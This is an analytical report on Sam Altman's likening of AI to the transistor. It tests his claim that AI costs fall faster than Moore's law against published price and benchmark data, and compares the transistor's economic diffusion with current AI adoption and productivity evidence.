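# Sam Altman's comparison of AI to the transistor

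## What Altman said, and what he was comparing

In February 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that AI might turn out to be like the transistor economically. He meant that it could be a scientific discovery that industry can scale up, that ends up in nearly every product, and that benefits a great many people. He has repeated the comparison several times since, and he pairs it with the claim that the cost of using AI falls much faster than chips improve under Moore's law.

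### The transistor and Moore's law

A transistor is a small semiconductor device that switches or amplifies electric current. In the main type used in today's chips, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. The transistor therefore works as a switch with no moving parts, and its on and off states can represent 1 and 0. A few transistors wired together can carry out a logical operation such as AND or NOT, and enough of them make a processor or a memory.

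John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor in December 1947 in William Shockley's group at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. For about a decade, manufacturers made transistors one at a time and assemblers wired them into circuits. In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor each worked out how to make a whole circuit in a single piece of semiconductor, called an integrated circuit or chip. A factory prints all the transistors on a chip together, so making each one smaller yields more of them for roughly the same work, and a leading chip now holds tens of billions.

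Moore's law is a trend that Gordon Moore noticed in this process, and three versions of it are in circulation. In 1965 Moore, then head of research at Fairchild, plotted the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he guessed that it would keep doing so for another decade. In 1975, after co-founding Intel, he slowed the forecast to a doubling about every two years. The third version, a doubling every 18 months, is usually attributed to David House, a colleague at Intel, who was describing chip performance. Performance rose faster than the transistor count because the transistors were also getting faster. Moore later protested that he had never said 18 months.

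Over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about 100 and doubling every two years gives 32, but neither figure measures a change in price.

### "Three Observations"

Altman published *Three Observations* on his personal blog on February 9, 2025, the day before an international AI summit began in Paris. The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its three observations concern the economics of building it. Altman admits that the term AGI is poorly defined, and uses it for a system that can handle increasingly complex problems in many fields about as well as a person.

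Altman's first claim is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by about the same amount. These resources are chiefly data, the computing used to build the model (training), and the computing used to run the finished model to produce an answer (inference). He thinks the gains are predictable and that developers can keep getting them by spending "arbitrary amounts of money".

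The second observation is the one about cost. The price of using a given level of AI, Altman wrote, falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use. His evidence is the price per token. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which models read and write and by which their makers bill. Between GPT-4, an OpenAI model of early 2023, and GPT-4o, its successor of mid-2024, he put the fall at about 150-fold. He then set this beside Moore's law, "2x every 18 months", and called the AI trend "unbelievably stronger". (Taken at face value, three years would bring a thousandfold fall in price, against a fourfold rise under Moore's law.)

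Third, he wrote that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and that he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His case for continued investment depends on this claim, because the logarithm in his first observation means that each further step of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. If the value of each step grows by more than a factor of ten, the spending still pays off, and pays off better the further it goes. Altman gave figures for the falling cost but none for the super-exponential value.

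The transistor comes up twice in the essay. Early on it is just one item in a list of tools that people have built on one another's work, between electricity and the computer. The comparison proper comes later, after Altman has asked the reader to imagine a million AI agents working as junior software engineers, and then similar agents in every other profession that deals mainly in information:

> In some ways, AI may turn out to be like the transistor economically

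He describes a big discovery that "scales well" and seeps into almost every corner of the economy. People don't think much about transistors or the companies that make them, he writes, "and the gains are very widely distributed". But they do expect their computers, cars and toys to perform miracles.

Altman hedged that sentence heavily. "In some ways" leaves open which ways, "may turn out" makes it a guess about the future, and "economically" limits the likeness to costs, markets and who benefits. In other respects he plainly does not think that AI is like a transistor. He expects AI to feel like a co-worker, and in the same essay he called AGI just another tool in one sense, and in another sense the start of something for which it is hard not to say "this time it's different". So it is fair to hold him to the economic comparison, but not to the view that AI is a component like any other.

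### From the newsletter to the Senate

A month later, Altman made the comparison without the earlier hedges in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter on technology and business strategy, asked whether a website with a billion daily users or the best AI model would be worth more in five years. Altman chose the website. When Thompson remarked that a lot of companies now had state-of-the-art models, Altman replied that the transistor was his "favorite historical analog" for what AGI would be like. He said AGI would be plentiful and cheap, would spread into everything, and "on its own will not be a differentiator".

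In the essay, Altman uses the analogy to reassure the public that the benefits will spread. In the interview, he uses it to answer a question about competition, and implies that merely having AGI will not set one company apart from another. He went on to say where he thought a company could still gain an edge, including by having the very best models. The two claims are compatible, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

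On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation at a hearing on competition with China. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), repeated the cost claim almost word for word, with the same tenfold yearly fall and 150-fold example, and again contrasted it with Moore's law. But he did not liken AI to the transistor in the statement or at the hearing. The statement mentions transistors only to explain Moore's law.

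He had also changed two things since February. One was the doubling period for Moore's law, which he now gave as "roughly every two years". This is Moore's figure from 1975, and it is correct for the number of transistors on a chip. The slower rate helps Altman's case, if anything, because it makes the contrast with AI larger.

The other change is that Altman replaced the third observation with a claim that improving an AI model takes less and less time. He told the senators that the typical wait between the introduction of a benchmark (a standard test) and a computer beating humans at it had shrunk from 20 years to five, and then to one or two. He moved the point about the super-exponential value of intelligence into the first principle, as a reason to expect that more investment would benefit society, but dropped the explicit statement that exponentially increasing investment need not stop.

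In his spoken remarks, Altman compared AI to the internet. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had opened the hearing by praising the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s and recommending the same for AI. Altman took up the comparison, saying that AI would be "at least as big as the internet, maybe bigger", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record of the hearing. He then left his script to talk about growing up in St. Louis with a computer in the attic. The internet comparison suited the occasion because Altman, like Cruz, wanted similarly light regulation for AI.

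Two of Altman's other remarks that day bear on the comparison, and both appear in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), published by the news site Tech Policy Press. He told Senator Ted Budd that the cost of AI would eventually "converge to the cost of energy", because robots would make chips and network equipment ever cheaper while "an electron is an electron". On this view, the price of AI cannot fall below the cost of energy, a limit he had not mentioned in his written statement. When Senator Eric Schmitt asked about online censorship, Altman warned that it is easy to make "too many analogies", though he was speaking of AI and social media.

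After the hearing, nine senators sent Altman written questions. He did not mention the transistor in any of his answers. He came closest to the subject of that comparison when he replied to Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who asked whether, once OpenAI had earned enormous returns, the federal government would have a responsibility to see that the benefits reached all Americans equitably. Altman answered that OpenAI was not yet profitable, and that the government should ensure that Americans "have the freedom to access and benefit from AI". Schatz had asked about an equitable share of the returns, which is more than the freedom to use the technology.

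### The fullest version, and what came after

Altman gave his most complete account of the analogy on July 22, 2025, at a conference on bank capital rules in Washington. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked him how AI compared with earlier technologies and whether he had an analogy. He said that people liken AI to the industrial revolution, but that his favorite comparison was the transistor. Gross (2025) highlighted that choice in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential*, written for the news service States Newsroom, since many people would have chosen the internet.

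The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records Altman describing the transistor's history in stages. First came a piece of deep physics that was very hard to discover but easy to understand afterwards. Then there was "a short period of time" in which semiconductor companies boomed. Most of those companies have since receded into the background, he said, with exceptions like TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips for much of the industry. The value has "sort of diffused throughout all of society as a massive productivity win". Altman used the room as an example, since it was full of transistors but everyone in it saw microphones, screens and cameras. He expected the same of AI, and soon, saying "I don't think you'll be talking about AI companies for very long".

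In the essay and the testimony, Altman had compared Moore's law to the falling price of AI, but before the bankers he likened it to AI's scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as developers put in more resources. A scaling law relates a model's quality to the resources put into it, whatever the year, while the cost claim is about how the price of a fixed level of quality changes from year to year. Moore's law resembles the cost claim more closely because it also describes change over time. Altman was speaking off the cuff, and the slip is easy to make in conversation, but anyone checking the comparison has to decide which of the two to check.

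Altman also made a stronger claim about cost than before. He said OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence by more than a factor of ten in each of the last five years and would probably do so for another five. He said AI differs from the transistor in two ways. He knew of no precedent for work that cost $10,000 one year and a dollar or less the next, and he expects AI to design its own successor at some point, which a transistor cannot do. He did not think everything would get cheaper at this rate. He suggested that by 2030 an application that once cost $100,000 to write might cost ten cents, while the price of an emergency parcel delivery could have risen tenfold, because robots will take longer.

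In October 2025, Altman spoke to Thompson again for Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. Early on, Thompson suggested that OpenAI wanted to be the Windows of AI. Altman demurred, saying "I always struggle with the historical analogies" because he gets caught up on the differences. A few answers later, Thompson asked whether a single company would take the whole consumer market. Altman said he would bet against it, since AI would "seep everywhere into every consumer product and every enterprise product too", and called the transistor his favorite historical analogy.

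Altman made different comparisons in the autumn of 2026. Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, criticized him in Fortune for choosing the wrong period of history. Koopman would prefer another Industrial Revolution, and fears that the Renaissance model would lead AI to elite patronage instead of widespread prosperity. Later that month Altman told the Stripe co-founder John Collison, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), that children making video games with AI reminded him of the early internet. On December 1, in a report from an Amazon cloud-computing conference, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, Mike Moore (2026) wrote that Altman spoke of a "new renaissance". None of these comparisons amounts to a retraction of the transistor one, which he may well still like best.

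### Four claims

Put together, the statements of 2025 contain four separate claims:

1. The cost of AI falls fast, and faster than Moore's law.
2. AI will enter nearly every product and every part of the economy.
3. The companies that make it will fade from view.
4. The gains will spread widely.

Altman has not made these claims equally often. He said AI will get into everything all four times he drew the analogy: in the essay, to the bankers and in both interviews with Thompson. He said the makers would fade from view and the gains would reach society at large only in the essay and to the bankers. One claim can also be true without the others. A product can get cheap without getting into everything, and a company can earn a great deal of money after people stop talking about it.

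Altman wrote that the gains from transistors are "very widely distributed", which means that many people benefit, not that users get most of the gains. Suppose that a technology creates $100 billion of value a year, that its makers keep $90 billion, and that the remaining $10 billion reaches a billion people at $10 each. Its gains are very widely distributed, even though nine-tenths of them go to the makers. Conversely, users could keep nearly all the gains without those gains being widely distributed, if the only significant users were a few hundred large firms. Altman's sentence is also about transistors, in the present tense, and it extends to AI only through the phrase "may turn out". Later in the same essay he warned that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up", so he does not seem to think that gains spread widely by themselves.

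## Does the cost of AI fall faster than Moore's law?

The price of getting the same quality of answer from AI falls much faster than Moore's law. Recent estimates mostly say it falls by a factor of between five and thirteen a year, so Altman's figure of ten is a reasonable approximation. However, the example he gave doesn't support that figure, and the cost of doing a task with the best model available at the time has often risen.

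### Two rates on one scale

Moore's law predicts about 1.6-fold growth a year if the doubling takes 18 months, and about 1.4-fold if it takes two years. Altman says the price of AI falls tenfold a year. At that rate, the price would halve every 3.6 months, five times as fast as the 18-month version of Moore's law.

Moore's law has lasted much longer than the fall in AI prices. Fifty years of 18-month doublings multiply to about 10 billion. A tenfold yearly fall would match that in ten years, but the AI trend is not yet that old. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, its first commercial language model, in June 2020. Even if prices had fallen tenfold in each of the next five years, the total would be 100,000-fold, which 18-month doublings take 25 years to reach. Moore's law "changed the world", as Altman put it, by continuing for decades, which the AI trend has not yet done.

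The two figures also measure different things. Moore's law counts components, while Altman's figure is the lowest price at which a customer can buy a given level of AI performance. A fairer comparison would use the price of a fixed amount of computing. The economist William Nordhaus published a long historical series of such prices in 2007, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) cites it as evidence that computing costs fell faster than Moore's original prediction over certain periods. Using computing prices would narrow the gap between the two figures but probably not close it, because even a price that halved every year would fall by a factor of only 2 a year.

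### The 150-fold example

OpenAI publishes its prices, so the 150-fold price drop that Altman cites from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is easy to check. Developers pay one rate for input tokens, which they send to the model, and a higher rate for output tokens, which the model generates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the two rates into one price. Its figures match a mix of three input tokens to one output token.

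| Model | Date | Input / output price per million tokens | Blended price | Fall since GPT-4 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | $30 / $60 | $37.50 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | $5 / $15 | $7.50 | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 18, 2024 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.26 | 143-fold | 40-fold |
| GPT-4o (new version) | August 6, 2024 | $2.50 / $10 | $4.38 | 8.6-fold | 4.6-fold |

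The largest drop in GPT-4o's prices, on input tokens in August, is 12-fold, far short of 150-fold. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, comes close. Its blended price is 143 times lower than GPT-4's, with a 200-fold fall on input tokens and a 100-fold fall on output tokens. So Altman probably meant the mini model.

Whether the mix-up matters depends on which of GPT-4's abilities a customer needed. In July 2024, GPT-4o mini was available for a 143rd of GPT-4's original price. In Epoch AI's data, it solved 48 percent of the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, against 23 percent for a 2023 version of GPT-4. But it didn't reach GPT-4's 86 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

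The example doesn't fit Altman's own rule of a tenfold fall each year either. The fall is 40-fold a year using the mini model and four- or fivefold using GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash would have been a better example. Google released it on February 5, 2025, four days before he published the essay, at a blended price of 18 cents. It scored 88 percent on MMLU, so GPT-4's level on that exam had become more than 200 times cheaper in 23 months, or about 17-fold a year.

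### Independent measurements

The tenfold figure was in use before Altman cited it. In November 2024, Guido Appenzeller of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, drew a line falling tenfold a year through a chart of AI prices. He found that the price of matching GPT-3's score on the MMLU benchmark had fallen 1,000-fold in three years. The price of reaching a score nearer GPT-4's had fallen 62-fold since March 2023.

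Epoch AI did the same thing more systematically in 2025, using six benchmarks that covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and people's preferences between answers. For each benchmark, it took an older model's score as a threshold, found the cheapest model that had reached that score at each date, and fitted a trend to the prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

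The upper part of that range is somewhat doubtful. GPT-4 scored only 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25 percent, so a model did not have to be very good to match it. The fastest price drops came from the latest year of data, and Epoch AI warned at the time that they might not persist. The method also compared prices per token and ignored how many tokens each model needed. Epoch AI conceded in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that its older data "isn't ideal evidence", partly because developers may have tuned their models to the tests or trained them on the questions.

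Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, fixed the problem with token counts. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens, which gives the cost of sitting the whole test. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They concentrated on models that offered the best score for the money when they appeared, and estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell:

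- On GPQA Diamond it fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5.
- On a set of competition mathematics problems it fell 11.7-fold a year, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, it fell 4.7-fold a year. This estimate rests on only 13 data points, and the interval is so wide that it includes no fall at all.

They summarize this as a five- to tenfold fall in cost each year. The fall was much faster for high scores than for low ones, at 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold in the bottom band. When they included every model, not just those offering the best value for money, the rates dropped by almost half.

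Gundlach and colleagues also tried to work out why prices fall. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of a given GPQA Diamond score from open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. They attributed a factor of 1.43 to cheaper hardware and the remaining 3.2 to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and model designs. For all models, the price fell 5.3-fold a year, and dividing this by 4.6 leaves a factor of only about 1.15 for thinner profit margins. The same calculation for the mathematics problems gives about 2.5, so the effect of competition is hard to estimate.

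The hardware figure may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues took it from Epoch AI work and treated it as a 30 percent yearly fall in cost, but the title of that work refers to a 30 percent yearly rise in performance per dollar. That would make the hardware factor 1.3 and the algorithmic factor 3.5. Either way, AI chips are getting cheaper at roughly the pace of Moore's law, and the cost of AI is falling faster than that mostly because of software.

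Some of the fall in price also comes from developers shifting costs from running models to training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts the 3.2-fold estimate and gives this shift as a further reason why raw prices fall faster than that. A developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, either by training it for longer than usual or by having it imitate a larger model (distillation). Making a model ten times cheaper to run in this way takes roughly ten to a hundred times as much computing in training, which leaves the developer with a larger training bill to recover.

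Du found much slower declines. Prices took 1.1 years to halve in the cheapest tier of models and 1.55 years in the middle tier, which means they fell about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Flagship prices followed no steady trend. But Du tracked the prices of whatever models were on sale in each tier, and those models kept improving. Du also defined the tiers by price, with flagships costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that gets cheap enough drops out of its tier and no longer lowers the average there. The results therefore show much more about what sellers charge for their product lines than about the price of a fixed level of AI.

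In a February 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of AI falls by a factor of "very roughly" five to ten a year. By September, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the year-over-year fall at 13-fold, and wrote that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. None of these estimates is precise, but even a fivefold fall is more than three times the yearly factor of Moore's law.

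### Cost per task

People who use AI for work pay for finished jobs, and the cost of a job is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it takes. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens to fix a bug. The fix costs 20 cents. A year later the price has fallen tenfold, to $1 per million tokens, but the customer now uses an agent that reads the surrounding code, tries several repairs and tests each one. The agent uses 400,000 tokens, so the cost of the fix doubles to 40 cents.

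This shows why the price per token is a poor guide to what people end up paying. It doesn't refute Altman, whose claim was about the cost of a given level of AI. The old 20,000-token fix would now cost two cents, and the customer presumably chooses the 40-cent one because it is better.

The price per token can also understate how fast the cost of AI is falling. In April 2025, o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer), needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, according to Epoch AI. The newer model cost around three times as much per token, but the total cost of the task was about a third as much, a rate of decline of about fivefold a year.

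For the best models, the growth in tokens has more than offset the savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress disappeared when they held the cost of the test constant. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

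The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will last, because the training behind reasoning models helps mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs, which cost money every time. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any particular achievement soon drops. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, a tenfold yearly fall brings that to $500 in two years. Both can be right, because the newest achievements can stay expensive even as the cost of earlier ones falls.

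In his October 2026 conversation with John Collison, which appeared in Chinese in Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), Altman recalled that a few years earlier it was hard to get any real benefit from spending more than a dollar on computing for one problem. He said that a user can now put a whole team of agents on it, and that the amount worth spending is growing exponentially.

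List prices for the top models have also been rising. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5.1 and $5 for GPT-5.5. Its GPT-6 Astra then launched at about 2.5 times the token price of the model it replaced, according to The AI Downside's *‘Expensive AF’* (2026), a roundup of complaints from the programmers' forum Hacker News. One user there calculated that the older model reached the same score on a general intelligence index for about 40 percent of the cost. The blog exists to document AI's downsides, so it will pick out unhappy customers, but the price rise is easy to verify.

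Total spending became a problem for OpenAI's customers in 2026. Morales (2026) reported in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* that Altman called their worries about cost "a huge issue" in June. Altman kept hearing the complaint "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1", and Morales adds that clients had not raised cost with OpenAI before. At the same event, Altman said the company's heaviest internal user used about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

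Yet the average token had become cheaper. Noren (2026), in *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million*, cites a figure from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, for what firms actually paid over a year. The figure is second-hand, but if it is about right, a firm paying average prices had to use more than four times as many tokens before its bill went up. (At $2.50 per million, 100 billion tokens a month would cost $250,000.) That fits the other half of Altman's second observation, that lower prices lead to much more use. It is less clear that all this use is worth the money. In TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026), the Stanford professor Christopher Potts discussed his research on what he calls "tokenflation", the possibility that token use is growing faster than the measurable value it produces.

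### Energy, chips and what to charge for

Altman told the Senate that the cost of AI would eventually converge to the cost of energy, but energy is still a small part of it. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (May 2026), Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the buildings and equipment lasted five years on average, they would cost $7.6 billion a year. Even if electricity made up all of the operating expenses, it would be about a tenth of the total annual cost. Servers account for 60 percent of the cost of owning such a center.

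So if robots one day built chips and data centers for nothing, as Altman imagines, computing would become roughly ten times cheaper once, the equivalent of a single year of his trend. After that, the price could fall further only if energy became cheaper or each task used less of it. Better algorithms and more efficient chips reduce the energy used per task, so the price of energy does not set a fixed floor under the price of a given level of AI. However, nearly all further declines would have to come from those improvements.

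Epoch AI gives two other reasons why the fall might slow. Models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities, however well their developers train them. And small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured trend may make them look better than they are.

The more immediate constraint is the supply of chips. In July 2026 Altman told the YouTube interviewer Ti Morse that the biggest physical bottleneck to making intelligence abundant was transistors, meaning chip-manufacturing capacity, followed by electricity. He admitted that OpenAI had badly underestimated how much computing it would need, according to a Chinese translation by 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, and that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic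 and threefold at OpenAI. When chips are scarce, a developer that learns to serve each customer with half the computing can use the spare capacity to serve others, so it has less reason to cut its price. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, attributed the subscription plans that OpenAI introduced in September to the same shortage, since assistants that run constantly will be costly to provide.

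By October 2026 Altman had turned against pricing AI by the token, although his original evidence was a price per token. The last chapter of the Cheeky Pint interview is titled "Token pricing is fake". According to Huxiu, OpenAI had planned to charge for its next generation of models by the task instead of by the token. Customers objected strongly because they didn't trust a price whose basis they couldn't see, and they preferred to pay by the token even if a wasteful model used more of them. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some large customers had already agreed to pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a support request.

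In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using about $10 million of computing. Altman bet Collison that within a year of that proof OpenAI could produce it again for one percent of the cost, using smarter models and better ways of organizing them. He expects OpenAI to become ten times more efficient each year at turning computing into results, so a hundredfold saving would be ten times better than his own trend. Part of the saving should come easily, because the $10 million included the cost of finding out how many agents to use, how capable each should be and how long to let them run.

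## How the transistor spread through the economy, and how AI is spreading

AI has reached ordinary workers much faster than the transistor reached ordinary products. Less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about two in five employed Americans use generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for work in a given week. But most of them use it for a small part of their work, and its effect on national productivity is still too small to detect, a stage the transistor took decades to get past.

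### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call technologies used throughout the economy general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory in 1995, with three tests: most sectors use the technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and the industries that use it make inventions of their own that depend on it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists semiconductors as an example, along with steam engines and electricity.

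The third test separates a general-purpose technology from a merely popular product. A better chip makes it worthwhile to design a better camera, and camera sales give the chipmaker a reason to improve the chip again. Each firm's investment makes the other's more profitable, but neither gets paid for that benefit, so both tend to invest too little and too late. The chipmaker may hold off on a better chip until a product needs it, while the camera designer waits for that chip.

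### From hearing aids to microprocessors

The first transistors were noisy and fragile, and they cost several times as much as the vacuum tubes they replaced. They sold in products where small size and low power were worth the extra money. Sonotone put one in a hearing aid at the end of 1952, alongside two miniature tubes, and within a couple of years most new hearing aids had no tubes. The Regency TR-1, the first transistor radio on the American market, came out in the autumn of 1954. It had four transistors and cost $49.95, or around $600 in today's money.

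Military buyers cared less about price because missiles needed light, reliable parts. In the late 1950s the armed forces bought between a third and a half of American semiconductor output by value. When integrated circuits first went on sale, the government bought nearly all of them, largely for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer. It was still buying more than a third in 1968.

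Computer makers moved from tubes to transistors in the late 1950s, and Intel put a whole processor on one chip in 1971. Pocket calculators and digital watches followed within a year or two, and personal computers in the mid-1970s. Texas Instruments released Speak & Spell, a talking toy, in 1978, and ordinary cars got electronic engine controls around 1980. So the transistor took about thirty years to reach everything on Altman's list of computers, TVs, cars and toys.

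The transistor easily passes the third test. In 1958, for example, a surgeon in Stockholm performed the first pacemaker implant. The device contained transistors, and a version with vacuum tubes would have been far too big and hot to put inside a person.

### Why productivity lagged

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3 percent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but only about half as fast from then until the mid-1990s, while firms were filling their offices with computers.

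Three years later, the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, using the history of factory power. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but electric motors drove less than 5 percent of American factory machinery in 1899 and only about half of it around 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity saved some fuel by replacing the engine with a big motor, but they kept the shafts.

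The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up light single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap an old one that still worked. Manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

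Computers followed a similar path. US productivity growth rose to nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, and economists traced much of the increase to making and using information technology. Reorganization probably doesn't fully explain the delay, because computers had earlier been too small a share of the nation's equipment to affect total productivity much, and statisticians struggled to count improvements such as a cash machine that works at night.

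The productivity boom of the mid-1990s came 48 years after Bell Labs invented the transistor, 24 years after the first microprocessor and 14 years after the IBM PC of 1981. The IBM PC is perhaps the fairest comparison for ChatGPT, because both put an older technology into a form that office workers could easily use. The same lag after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put AI's productivity boom around 2036.

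### How many firms and workers use AI

AI meets the test of continued improvement, judging by how fast the price of a given level of performance is falling. It is harder to say how widely firms use AI, because the answer depends on how the question is asked.

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share of firms that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to include any business function, and the figure rose to about 17 percent.

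The rate has since risen to 25.0 percent in the survey period ending November 1, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultant Kent Applied. The bureau changed the wording again in October because of an executive order, and it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference, since the rate was 24.6 percent just before the change and 24.2 percent just after.

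Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted some kind of AI. Most of the gap comes from differences in firm size. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ over half of all workers. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. By October 2026, about 41 percent of them used it, compared with 23 percent of the smallest firms, according to Willison's reading of the Census data.

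Figures for particular kinds of firm are higher still. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the US businesses in payment data from Ramp, a spending-management company, paid for AI in September 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), apparently using the same data, puts the share at more than half of "all businesses", but Ramp's customers are not a cross-section of American firms. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI. More than a third of the respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

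The Census figure is the best guide to how many firms use AI, and it varies a lot by industry. In May 2026 it was 39.7 percent in the information sector but around 14 percent in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. AI is widely used, but it has not yet reached "almost every corner of the economy".

Altman predicted that AI would get into products, but these surveys don't quite measure that. A shop owner can use accounting software with AI inside it without knowing. In late 2025, about a tenth of the Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. If AI disappears into other products as transistors did, surveys like these will miss more and more of its use.

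### How much they use it

Most use of generative AI is light. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used it, but only one occupation in six passed 70 percent, and no single task reached that level of use.

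The task someone was doing explained only about 11 percent of the variation in who used AI. Task and individual differences together explained 44 percent. So some people use AI for much of their work while others in the same job ignore it. People who had been using it six months earlier used it for more tasks than newer users did. This suggests that people will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, although keen people may just have started sooner.

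The pattern inside firms is similar. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed about 117,000 responses to extra Census questions on AI. The response rate was around 10 percent, so the figures are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. Two-thirds of firms used AI only to help workers with their tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones.

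That looks a lot like a factory buying an electric motor but keeping its old drive shafts. There are exceptions, such as biologists who plan experiments around protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system. But AI is still at an early stage on the third test, invention by the industries that use the technology.

### The effect on productivity

Bick and colleagues give a simple formula for what all this use adds up to:

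**Productivity gain = the sum, over all tasks, of (the task's share of all work × the share of workers using AI for it × the gain from using it)**

If a task makes up 10 percent of all work, 40 percent of the people who do it use AI, and AI lets them get 25 percent more done, AI raises the economy's productivity by 1 percent. A large gain on one task has a much smaller effect on the whole economy because people also do other work, and some do the same task without AI.

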